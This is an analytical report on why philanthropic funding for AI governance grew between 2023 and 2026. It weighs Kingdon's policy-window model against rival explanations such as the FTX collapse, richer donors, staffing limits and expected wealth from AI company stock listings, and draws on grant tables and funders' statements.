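A policy window opens when a new problem or a change in politics creates a chance for a proposal to be adopted. Someone still has to connect the problem, the politics and the proposal. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they typically have a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. The window rarely stays open for long. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or they may try to act, fail and lose interest. The event that alarmed them may drop out of the news, or the sympathetic minister may leave office. The window may also close because nobody has a usable proposal.

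Kingdon was explaining what governments take up, not where donors put their money. Applying his model to AI grants takes a longer argument:

1. From early 2023, governments were unusually open to proposals on AI risk.
2. That openness raised the expected return on policy work.
3. Funders gave more because of it.
4. The arguments for giving had not changed.

The conclusion is that the policy window drove the increase in funding. The first three premises, if true, make the window one cause of the increase. The fourth is meant to rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, new arguments, but the conclusion also requires that richer donors and a larger supply of grantees mattered less than the window.

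### How open governments were

Public concern about AI rose quickly. The Pew Research Center found in August 2023 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022. GovAI reported, in the title of early results from its own survey, that people in the United States and Europe "overwhelmingly and increasingly" agreed that AI needs careful management. Neither result shows that voters put AI ahead of prices or health care, so the polls better explain why politicians felt safe taking up AI than why they felt they had to.

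Hearings are better evidence, because legislators choose how to spend their time. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Yoshua Bengio testified to senators in July and Samuel Hammond to a House committee in December, according to links in GovAI's report on the year. The Senate also held nine private forums on AI that autumn. GovAI's director, writing for donors, said that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" to the possibility that AI could transform society, and the hearings support his claim.

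The legislative record is less impressive. According to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the forums and the accompanying plan for legislation led to no meaningful AI law in 2024. California's legislature passed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, but the governor vetoed it. The EU passed its AI Act, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021. The main change after ChatGPT was a late dispute over how the Act should treat general-purpose models.

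Ministers and officials acted much faster than legislatures. Within twelve months of ChatGPT's release, Britain had funded a taskforce and held a summit, and President Biden had signed his executive order, all without new laws. Governments were therefore unusually open to proposals in 2023, but they were most open to measures that an executive could take alone, which are also the easiest for a successor to undo.

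### What a window does to the value of a grant

Whether money for policy work goes further when governments are listening depends on how sure the funder is that the policy would help.

Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of gaining 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of losing 100, which made it worth 20 units on average. The table is this report's extension of his example, and the probabilities it adds are illustrative guesses, not any funder's estimates.

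| Situation | Chance of gaining 100 | Chance of losing 100 | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original grant | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| A window opens | 60% | 30% | 30 units | $33,333 |
| A new argument removes most of the doubt about harm | 55% | 5% | 50 units | $20,000 |
| Both happen | 82.5% | 7.5% | 75 units | $13,333 |

The window raises by half the chance that the grant has any effect, good or bad, so the expected benefit also rises by half, from 20 units to 30. A new argument instead leaves the chance of an effect at 60% but shifts most of the probability of harm to the good outcome, perhaps because the funder has learned how to write the rule so that developers can't evade it.

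If *p* is the chance of a gain and *q* the chance of an equal loss, the grant is worth 100 × (*p* − *q*). A window multiplies both chances by the same factor, *k*, making the grant worth 100 × *k* × (*p* − *q*). Because the two chances can't add up to more than 100%, *k* can't exceed 1.67 here, so a window could raise the grant's value to at most about 33 units. An argument that removed all doubt about harm could raise it to 60 units without any change in politics.

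The formula also applies when the funder can't tell whether a policy is good. If gain and loss are equally likely, at 30% each, a policy window raises both to 45% and the grant's expected value stays at zero. If harm is more likely than gain, say 30% against 20%, the same window increases the expected loss from 10 units to 15, so the funder should become more cautious when a window opens.

Muehlhauser's doubts about chip subsidies are an example. Congress passed a large programme of them in 2022, so there was clearly a political opportunity, but that did not settle whether the subsidies did good or harm.

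A policy window alone can still change a funder's decision. A funder willing to pay up to $40,000 per unit would reject the original grant but accept it once the window opened. The window has a larger effect when a new argument arrives at the same time. In the table, the window alone adds 10 units and the argument alone adds 30, but together they add 55. The extra 15 units come from the combination, which is one reason the growth in funding can't be divided neatly between politics and ideas.

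The calculation assumes that a window helps good and bad proposals equally, but haste could favour the bad ones. If the chance of harm doubled to 40% while the chance of a gain rose to 60%, the grant would again be worth 20 units, so the window would have added nothing. Windows also attract opponents. Berger described a well-organised lobby that emerged in 2024 to oppose AI safety rules, and he thought the first version of the California bill had mobilised some of the lobby's influential members.

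These problems affect grants for expertise less than grants for a particular bill, because an adviser can also oppose a bad proposal. Expertise becomes more valuable as more decisions are being made, even if the funder does not know which decision is right. The premise that a window raises the return on policy work therefore holds for general expertise and for proposals that a funder already trusts, but not for proposals whose effects remain unclear, as most did in 2020.

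### What funders said at the time

Berger's review of March 2024 contains the clearest statement that politics influenced the money. Open Philanthropy had reviewed how to divide its budget between global health and catastrophic risks, a category covering both AI and pandemics. It judged causes by their importance, how much others neglected them, and their tractability, meaning how much a funder could achieve. On tractability, Berger pointed to "the raft of legislation, high-level international meetings", and the new safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. He added that the range of policies people considered possible had widened significantly.

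The organisation aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the following few years, if it could find good enough grants. Soon after the events, the funder itself gave political openness as one of its reasons for giving more.

Openness was only one of several reasons Berger gave. He also cited a fall in Open Philanthropy's assets and the disappearance of the FTX Future Fund, which he thought had made the remaining opportunities better value. He called the new attention to AI "a more complicated consideration". News coverage had made AI risk less neglected, but few other philanthropists were funding work on it, and faster progress in AI had made him personally think the subject more important. He did not say how much each reason mattered, and he was discussing catastrophic risks as a whole, not governance.

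The dates don't fit a simple response to politics either. Open Philanthropy began its review at the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release and before any government had responded. It lifted a pause on new commitments in this area early in 2023, before most of that year's political events. Yet by March 2024 its grants for catastrophic risks had not "increased much", Berger wrote, and the expansion in 2023 had been more about hiring than funding.

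A staff shortage explains much of the delay. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session in October, Muehlhauser wrote that his governance team was "turning down opportunities for lack of bandwidth constantly". The organisation was then advertising more than 20 jobs across its work on catastrophic risks, including one for American AI policy advocacy. It had already added over 30 people that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Berger later said it had lacked the staff to take up all the opportunities that public attention to AI had created.

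Hiring delays make the claim about funders' motives harder to test. If politics created good opportunities in 2023 and the funder needed a year to hire people to assess them, the money would arrive in 2024, after the politics had changed. A weak year for grants therefore does not disprove that the window mattered, but not every later grant is evidence that it did, since other causes could have acted during the delay.

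Later statements hardly mention a policy window. When Berger and Oehlsen explained in 2025 how the field had changed since its early days, they named faster progress in AI, wider agreement about the worst risks, new experimental evidence of those risks, and AI's geopolitical importance. The last concerns governments, but mostly their wish to compete with each other. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was expanding rapidly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and because it expected new donors to enter the field. EA Funds likewise argued for giving early because it expected a wave of donations that organisations would need time to prepare for.

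These later documents cover AI safety as a whole, so what they leave out is weak evidence about why any particular think tank got a grant. They do suggest that Open Philanthropy's leaders saw politics as a secondary reason for spending more on AI. Politics is a more plausible motive for the governance grants alone, and Muehlhauser's remark about turning work away supports this. But neither he nor a colleague published a statement in 2023 saying that the governance budget grew because governments were listening.

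### Growth that began before ChatGPT

The argument is weaker if funding was already growing before the window opened. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on catastrophic risks had increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, which means it nearly doubled each year on average. The doubling planned in 2024, if it took three years, would require growth of 26% a year. On these figures, spending grew much faster before governments became interested than the organisation expected it to grow afterwards.

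The comparison has two weaknesses. The earlier figure covers pandemics and the effective altruism community as well as AI, and it is unclear what Berger counted. The 2019 total should include the $55 million for CSET, and seven times that grant alone is $385 million, about half of what Open Philanthropy gave to all causes in 2023. He may have counted the number of grants, or spread large ones over several years. A boom in funding for these causes had also led Open Philanthropy to lower its standards for a time. It raised them again after FTX collapsed, so some of the money behind the early growth went to projects that it would later have rejected.

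The governance team's history is better evidence. Muehlhauser wrote in the Open Philanthropy session that he had held off hiring for several years because his strategy kept changing and a new recruit's job might soon disappear. He wished he had started by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 there was "an insane amount of stuff to do" and he felt he had to hire. That was before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, or at most a few weeks after. The larger 2022 grants to CNAS, the Wilson Center and the first Horizon fellows date from the same period.

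So the policy window did not start the growth, but it could have sustained it or changed what the money was for. By late 2022, Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about half and it had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks. Its governance grants might have levelled off without the political events of 2023. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but this claim is easier to defend than the claim that governments' sudden interest created the funding.

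### Whether funders opened the window

Open Philanthropy also worked to get politicians interested. One of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, which was newsworthy because of who signed it. An employee who joined the funder's governance team that June recalled in the Open Philanthropy session that colleagues had "spent a bunch of time finding additional people to sign it".

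Berger went further and wrote that policymakers would have acted more slowly without his organisation's earlier work to build the field. Grantees also contributed to the Bletchley summit and to Biden's order. If he is right, funders paid for experts who helped persuade governments to take the risk of extinction seriously, and the governments' interest then became a reason to pay for more experts.

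The order of events limits how much funders can have done to open the policy window. The British government announced its £100 million taskforce on 24 April 2023, five weeks before the statement appeared, so the statement cannot have prompted it. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause came a month before the taskforce and could have had some influence on it. The letter and the taskforce both followed ChatGPT, which brought AI to the public's attention without help from these funders' policy grants. Berger said the level of public interest had surprised him and his colleagues, which suggests they had not planned it.

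The statement could influence which concerns about AI governments took up. Within a month of it, Britain was preparing a summit on the dangers of the most advanced models, though public alarm about AI in early 2023 might have led mainly to rules on copyright, jobs or misinformation. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT changed the politics, and the funders' grantees helped to define the problem and had proposals ready.

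Policy entrepreneurs normally behave this way, and it doesn't make the argument about the window false. A grant for policy advice was more likely to matter in late 2023 than in 2021, regardless of who opened the window. But the funders had partly shaped the politics they were responding to, so some of the increase in 2023 and 2024 was an indirect result of money they had already spent.

Berger's account of Open Philanthropy's influence calls for some caution, because he had reasons both to overstate and to understate it. An annual review is meant to show that earlier grants worked, but by March 2024 journalists were accusing the organisation of having too much power over AI policy.

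### When the window narrowed

In 2023, AI models improved and politicians took more interest in AI safety, so a funder reacting to either one alone would have given more that year. In 2025, AI kept advancing but political interest in safety fell. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names. Berger dated the decline earlier, writing in March 2025 that 2024 had seen "less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023" and that the Paris summit had sidelined the subject.

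If political openness had been the main reason for governance grants, the grants should have fallen. The table shows Open Philanthropy's known awards to four recipients, in millions of dollars, by the year it made them.

| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND | 16.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| GovAI | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 0 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
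| Total | 19.0 | 14.8 | 25.6 |

The table leaves out the $6 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND's technology centre in either 2024 or 2025. Awards to these four rose in 2025 either way, by 23% if that gift dates from 2024 and by 114% if it dates from 2025.

Multi-year grants account for much of the increase. The award to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy covers two years, and Oxford's covers four. If only one year's share of each multi-year grant is counted, the total rises from about $14.6 million in 2024 to $15.8 million in 2025. On this measure the date of the RAND gift does matter, since it could turn the small rise into a fall of nearly a quarter or a rise of about half. These recipients therefore probably had roughly the same amount to spend each year, while the amount promised to them rose.

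Long commitments can also keep money flowing after a funder has lost interest, and they supplied some of the money that grantees spent in 2025. CNAS was still using its grant from July 2022, and CSET had enough to last the year. In its report on 2023, GovAI said it was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy covering most of its costs for two years. The grants recorded for 2024 look too small to fulfil that commitment, so some of the 2025 grants may have been later instalments of it, promised while the summits were still in favour.

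Earlier promises can't explain Open Philanthropy's awards to Oxford and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which it made in March and April 2025, two to three months after Trump revoked the order. Its staff may have begun their investigations before the election, but they were free to stop. Open Philanthropy chose terms lasting until 2027 and 2029, though a funder who believed the opportunity had passed could have offered a small one-year grant. Its open call for governance proposals, which offered grants of one or two years, also ran throughout 2025.

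There are some signs of a retreat. RAND, the recipient closest to Biden's order, received less each year, excluding the gift whose date is uncertain. Open Philanthropy probably also gave governance a smaller share of its AI budget and technical research a larger one. Berger's explanation partly fits the window argument, since he called progress on policy disappointing and technical research increasingly fruitful. But he attributed the better prospects for research mainly to models becoming capable enough for researchers to study long-predicted dangers in practice. He also thought his organisation should have expanded this research sooner, which suggests that technical grants would have grown even if Congress had stayed interested.

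Kingdon's model helps explain this pattern because it suggests two strategies for donors. They can chase windows, spending while politicians are attentive and stopping when they lose interest, or they can prepare by funding experts and proposals in quiet periods, because there is no time to produce them once a window opens. If donors were chasing windows, their spending should have dropped clearly in 2025. Donors who prepare value an open window mostly as proof that windows do open, and they treat a closed one as a reason to get ready for the next. They would therefore spend steadily on institutions through long grants, which is closer to what Open Philanthropy did. Its staff had also given the need to prepare as the reason for founding CSET in 2019.

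How far the window closed in 2025 is debatable. California and New York passed laws on advanced AI, the EU finished its code of practice, and Congress debated chip exports. Supporters of state laws and export controls had made some progress, although those who wanted federal safety rules or an international agreement had lost ground. A funder with grantees in all these areas had less reason to withdraw than the revocation of Biden's order would suggest.

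### Renewed attention in 2026

Governments returned to AI policy in 2026. In June, Trump issued an order on advanced models, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft federal law. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft would make the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI national, and strengthen and fund the renamed American institute. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long asked. The dialogue with China and the accord with six technology companies followed in September.

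Funding for policy work, or at least planned funding, grew too. In July Caleb Watney became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy, responsible for American AI policy and the organisation's government relations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He previously ran the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes scientific and industrial progress. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* says that each new grantmaker on his team should expect to allocate "tens of millions of dollars per year". One such grantmaker could allocate as much in a year as the four recipients in the table together received in 2025.

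The coincidence is weaker evidence for the policy window argument than it seems. AI models also improved quickly in 2026, and in July a large group of AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Events like that alarm both politicians and funders, so money and political attention would rise together even if neither influenced the other. A search for a managing director takes months, so Coefficient Giving may have begun this one before Trump's order and the House draft appeared.

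Berger's account of the strategy is closer to preparing for regulation than to responding to government interest. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that philanthropy should pay for technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", partly because regulators could later hire the people it had supported. He noted that the public safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. On this reasoning, a slow government is a reason to give, while the policy-window argument attributes the giving to government attention.

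The reaction to the House draft also shows that a policy window can go unused even when groups have money. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the bill because it would override state laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the groups expected public concern to bring a better offer later. He admits that he liked the draft, and he doubted that it would have passed in any case. He also complains more broadly that only a handful of organisations in Washington can turn new donations into political work, and that most of them are committed to the same tactics.

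If so, extra money may buy more of one strategy rather than a wider choice of proposals. It could also do harm, since Leicht thinks that large, visible spending by a few groups provokes opponents and has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI. Heavy giving during one policy window would then hurt everyone who wanted to use the next one.

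## Other explanations: new arguments, richer donors and more grantees

The policy-window argument assumes that the arguments for giving had not changed. But people use "new argument" loosely for at least three kinds of change. Strictly, a new argument is a reason that nobody had put forward before, such as a new way AI could cause a catastrophe. New evidence makes part of an old argument more likely to be true, as when an AI system does something people had predicted. Wider acceptance means more people believe the old argument, whether or not they have seen new evidence.

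Politicians' acceptance that AI poses a catastrophic risk is part of the policy window. When senators came to agree, a funder that had worried about the risk since 2015 learned little about the risk, but it did learn that senators might now listen to a proposal. Acceptance is a rival explanation for the growth in funding only where it spread among the funders.

### Old arguments and new evidence

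| What changed, 2022 to 2026 | New argument | New evidence | Wider acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for catastrophic risk | Little | Experiments on AI models; the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | Scientists, company heads and politicians, from 2023 |
| Shorter forecasts of transformative AI | None | Faster progress on software tasks and benchmarks | Coefficient Giving's leaders, mostly in 2025 and 2026 |
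| Ideas for controlling AI | Some, mostly in the details | Early results from model tests | Officials and legislators, from 2023 |

The argument about catastrophic risk hardly changed. Berger told Smith that about ten years earlier his organisation had reasoned that AI might shape everything, and that even a low probability of so large an outcome justified attention. In that argument, the value of prevention is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by what is at stake, so evidence that raises the probability from 1% to 5% makes prevention five times as valuable without changing the argument. The one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023 added signatures but no reasoning, so it counts as acceptance of the argument rather than a new one. Much of the evidence came later, and Berger said in 2026 that "exactly the stuff" his colleagues had predicted many years before was now happening.

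Shorter forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are the clearest case of new evidence. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. He cited METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and models that were writing large parts of new software. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent trends is how bubbles form.

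The same news changed some people's views at Open Philanthropy much more than others'. Berger wrote in March 2024 that some colleagues had already expected breakthroughs like those of the previous two years, while he had become more convinced of AI's importance because of them. A hypothetical example shows how the same evidence can change a sceptic's priorities while barely affecting those of a colleague who was already convinced. If one person gives fast progress an 80% chance and another gives it 30%, and both see a result that is four times as likely if progress is fast, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by four. The first person's estimate rises to 94% and the second's to 63%.

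Berger, who became the organisation's only chief executive in July 2023, had spent most of his time there on global health and had at first doubted that work on AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Karnofsky, his former co-chief executive, left to work on AI safety full-time. The change put someone less convinced in charge, so it is unlikely to have caused the growth on its own.

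Donors who expect transformative AI sooner may also spend more each year, even if they don't think AI is any more dangerous. A donor who wants to spend $10 billion before it arrives would give $500 million a year over 20 years, or $1 billion a year over ten. But some governance work would lose value. A law that takes five years to pass and enforce is of little use if the technology arrives in three, while a specialist who can join an agency next month becomes more useful.

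The new ideas for controlling AI come closest to new arguments. A threshold for computing power lets a government regulate a few of the largest models and leave small developers alone. Model evaluations let it wait to act until a system shows a dangerous ability. Both partly address the worry that regulation would do more harm than good, which should matter a lot to funders who share that worry. But researchers had published proposals similar to Muehlhauser's twelve ideas by 2020, and in 2023 he still thought any of his might backfire. Funders had better-developed options than before, but they had not resolved their doubts.

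The premise is therefore roughly right about arguments, but it leaves out the evidence. Unlike a policy window, evidence helps explain why AI giving kept growing in 2025, when Washington had lost interest in safety, and why technical research grew fastest. It does less to explain the governance grants of 2023. Berger says his own forecasts changed most in 2025 and early 2026, long after Open Philanthropy's $16 million in gifts to RAND.

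### Falling assets and the collapse of FTX

Greater wealth can't explain the growth in funding in 2023, because the main donors had become poorer. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz owned a lot of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. By March 2024 they had regained half of the loss, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Yet the organisation's annual giving across all causes nearly doubled in about two years, to more than $750 million, according to Berger.

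Open Philanthropy thought that this loss nevertheless strengthened the case for catastrophic risks relative to global health. Its reasoning depended on how many grants sat close to its minimum standard, or "bar", for good done per dollar. Take two imaginary lists of grants worth $10 million each:

- In global health, ten grants meet the bar, but eight of them only narrowly.
- In catastrophic risks, six grants meet it, and five of them do so by a wide margin.

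If the funder loses money and doubles its bar for grants, funding for global health falls from $100 million to $20 million and funding for catastrophic risks falls from $60 million to $50 million. The share going to catastrophic risks rises from 38% to 71%, even though the amount is smaller. A fall in assets can therefore explain a shift between causes but not a larger budget for either.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund could explain a larger budget. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. He wrote that the collapse cut the organisation's estimate of future funding for the field by more than half.

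By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit of funding grows with the logarithm of the total. If a field receives *F* dollars, the value of the next dollar is then proportional to 1/*F*, so halving the total doubles that value. If two funders each plan to give $100 million a year and one drops out, the other would have to give $200 million a year to restore the next dollar's original value. That doubling matches Open Philanthropy's plan to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks, though Berger did not derive the target this way.

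| If this had driven the governance grants | When they should have changed | By how much | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fall in Open Philanthropy's assets | Down from late 2022, with a partial recovery by early 2024 | Down by half, then by a quarter | Known governance awards rose in 2023 |
| The need to replace grants that FTX would have paid | Up within months of November 2022 | A few million dollars, since little of FTX's AI money clearly went to governance | RAND alone received $16 million in 2023, mostly for new programmes |
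| The loss of FTX's expected future giving | Up from 2023, as fast as staff could find grants | Up to about double, for pandemics as well as AI | Total grants for catastrophic risks rose little in 2023, but the funder planned to double them |

The last row fits best. Unlike politics, it also explains why Open Philanthropy's budget review began before governments had done much about AI. Dates alone can't separate the two causes much further, because FTX filed for bankruptcy only 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

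FTX's collapse also discouraged some grants. During the boom, when its standards were lower, Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. After raising its standards again, it asked the charity that owned the abbey to sell it. The loss of a rival donor made strong proposals more valuable to fund but ruled out weak ones, so the net effect on total funding is uncertain. The collapse also does not explain why Open Philanthropy chose policy in particular, since the Future Fund's AI grants had included little policy work.

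### Faster giving from 2025

Richer or more generous donors are a better explanation for the growth in 2025 and 2026. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving described Good Ventures as eager to speed up its giving.

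Good Ventures accounted for most of the increase in the organisation's giving in 2025. Total giving rose by at least $330 million, while giving by other donors rose by a little over $100 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health, so AI governance can have received only a small part of that.

Grants for other causes help separate the effect of richer donors from the effect of AI politics. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose by 117%, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, while its wider AI total rose by 109%. The political opening for AI in 2023 had no equivalent for pandemics, yet the two budgets grew at almost the same rate. However, they share a cause besides money, because the funder worries that someone could use AI to design a biological weapon.

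Global health is a cleaner comparison. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion for the year. The announcement, quoted by EA Funds, described a one-off surge and cited growing expectations of future giving by Good Ventures and others. The commitment grew nearly sixfold, compared with a rough tripling for AI, although neither AI summits nor forecasts of AI progress had made global health more urgent. The expectation of more money was evidently enough to produce this surge by itself. This doesn't prove that it also produced the one in AI, but it shows that a Coefficient Giving budget could jump in 2026 without a policy window.

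A larger budget does little to explain how a funder divides it. If donors had only become richer, governance should have kept its share of the AI budget, but that share probably fell in 2025.

### Staff time and organisations that could use a grant

A funder with money and reasons to give still needs people to find and check grants. While Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on catastrophic risks grew sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, its staff for that work only doubled, according to Berger, so the average employee handled about three and a half times as much money.

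A shortage of staff was still the main limit in 2026. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people that year, and some of the candidates for its AI work could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. Coefficient Giving also changed its procedures so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved the first $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, whereas an investigation used to take months.

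Larger grants also save staff time. The technical safety team's grants in 2025 averaged less than $800,000, and the single grant to Resolution was larger than all of them combined. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Governance grants grew on a smaller scale, with CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy going from modest grants to multi-year awards of $8 million or more. A shortage of grantmakers explains why one grant should cover two or three years of a think tank's work, because a long grant postpones the next investigation. A policy window might make a funder want more of that work, but it doesn't explain the longer grants.

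The number of organisations that could use a grant was also growing. Berger estimated in 2024 that the number of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had grown by around 50% a year, though he saw early signs of a slowdown. At that rate the number would double in about 20 months, so Open Philanthropy could have doubled its spending over a few years without lowering its standards, even if no government had become more interested.

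Earlier grants had created some of these opportunities. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a research training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 MATS was training cohorts of around 100 people several times a year, and it reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. GovAI's fellowships and Horizon's placements also increased the number of people policy institutes could hire. ChatGPT must have attracted some of these people to the field, so the growth in capacity was partly due to the rise in public attention.

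It is easier to train people than to start organisations. EA Funds argued in 2026 that the field had plenty of fellowships and courses but too few organisations to employ their graduates, and that whether a pilot project runs often depends on a first grant of $25,000. In policy, the shortage affects who receives the money. Leicht wrote that when Anthropic looked for a political group to support, only a few established advocacy organisations had credible political operatives in charge.

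Helping to start an organisation also takes much more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than expanding an existing one. Berger wrote in March 2026 that the effort could be worthwhile because new organisations could add more capacity later, and that teams would make this choice differently. A team that spends its year finding founders may therefore give away less money than one that renews existing grants, even if it is equally ambitious.

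A shortage of grantmaking staff explains why much of the money came later than the political developments of 2023, which a policy window alone does not explain. But a shortage can only delay grants, so it doesn't explain why funders wanted to make them. Open Philanthropy hired more grantmakers because it had already decided that the work deserved more money.

### Preparing for donors from AI companies

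Shorter forecasts were one of Coefficient Giving's two main reasons for speeding up its AI grants in 2026. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking had come to share them, partly because AI systems could write software with little supervision and AI companies' revenue was growing rapidly. Coefficient Giving added that most of its work would be worth doing even if the technology took much longer.

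The other reason was that many new donors might arrive. Groups that grew early could make better use of the new donors' money, so an early donation could be more useful than the same amount two years later.

This seems to conflict with Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2023, when it saw the loss of a future donor as a reason to give more, but the two claims concern different choices. FTX's collapse affected how to divide money between causes, while the expected donors affect when to spend it. Suppose a funder has $200 million to spend over two years and wants the field's total funding to be the same in both. If others will give $100 million each year, it should also give $100 million each year. If others will give $100 million this year and $200 million next year, it should give $150 million now and $50 million later. Still, if both the departure and the arrival of other donors can justify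 larger grants, a rise in grants is weak evidence for either explanation. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons and the surge in global health funding are better evidence.

The size of the expected wave depended on the stock market. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion, close to the $40 billion that Berger mentioned to Smith. In August, Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) also linked the movement's expected windfall to the listings. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how highly investors valued those companies. For example, a rule that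 reduced Anthropic's profits could also reduce funding for people who study such rules.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. The table uses figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), but recalculates the stock pledges at $87.64 a share, the closing price four days after the listing.

| Source of money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion in stock | In the fund, with no timetable for distributing it |
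| Employees' pledges | About $21 billion in stock | Most holders could not sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | About $49 billion in stock | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | About $118 billion in stock | Not legally binding; shares locked up for as long as a year |
| Anthropic's gift to Bay Area charities | $50 million | First $500,000 paid |
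| Anthropic's support for Public First Action | $40 million | Given during 2026 |

Some employees may have had cash to donate at once, because they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. But gifts to donor-advised funds can sit there for years, because the law sets no minimum yearly payout. OpenAI's part of the money would take longer to arrive because the company's IPO had been pushed to 2027, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in September in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. By December, OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027 and had lowered its fundraising targets because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

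Almost none of the expected money had therefore reached charities by late 2026. It could have affected AI governance grants only because existing funders spent more in anticipation of it. This anticipation helps to explain why grantmaking began to accelerate in 2026 before Anthropic's shares were on sale, and it would have increased grants regardless of what Congress was doing. It does not explain the RAND gifts of 2023 and probably explains little about the awards of early 2025.

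It is also unclear how much of the new money will go to policy. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what to expect, since the donors are individuals who will choose for themselves. A campaign for farm animals, whose organisers held dinners with staff at AI companies, had raised $2.3 million by July, according to Fortune (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that at least one Anthropic co-founder planned to give to a savings programme for American children.

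The main exception so far is Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than Open Philanthropy is known to have awarded in 2025 to RAND, GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Oxford's initiative combined. But it was a company's spending on policy advocacy, and Anthropic paid it before the listing.

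## Foundations that do not start from existential risk

The collapse of FTX and faster giving by Good Ventures can explain why existential-risk funders gave more, but neither should have had much effect on other donors. Ford, MacArthur and several other large foundations came to AI from their work on civil rights, democracy, journalism and labour. If they also gave more to AI policy after ChatGPT, something that affected both kinds of funder, such as public and political attention, probably contributed to the increase.

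### Their giving before ChatGPT

In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network (a philanthropic organisation backed by eBay's founder) and others set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Hoffman and Omidyar Network each gave $10 million, GeekWire reported. The first $7.6 million went to nine organisations, mainly for work on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made only about $2.1 million in grants that went almost entirely to AI governance.

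The best baseline comes from 2021, when researchers interviewed American and European foundations for the European AI Fund's *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?* (2021). The American programmes had budgets of $3 million to $14 million a year. MacArthur's, for example, spent more than $5 million a year. Most of the American programmes had grown over the previous few years, and the foundations planned to expand them further. European budgets were typically €1 million to €3 million.

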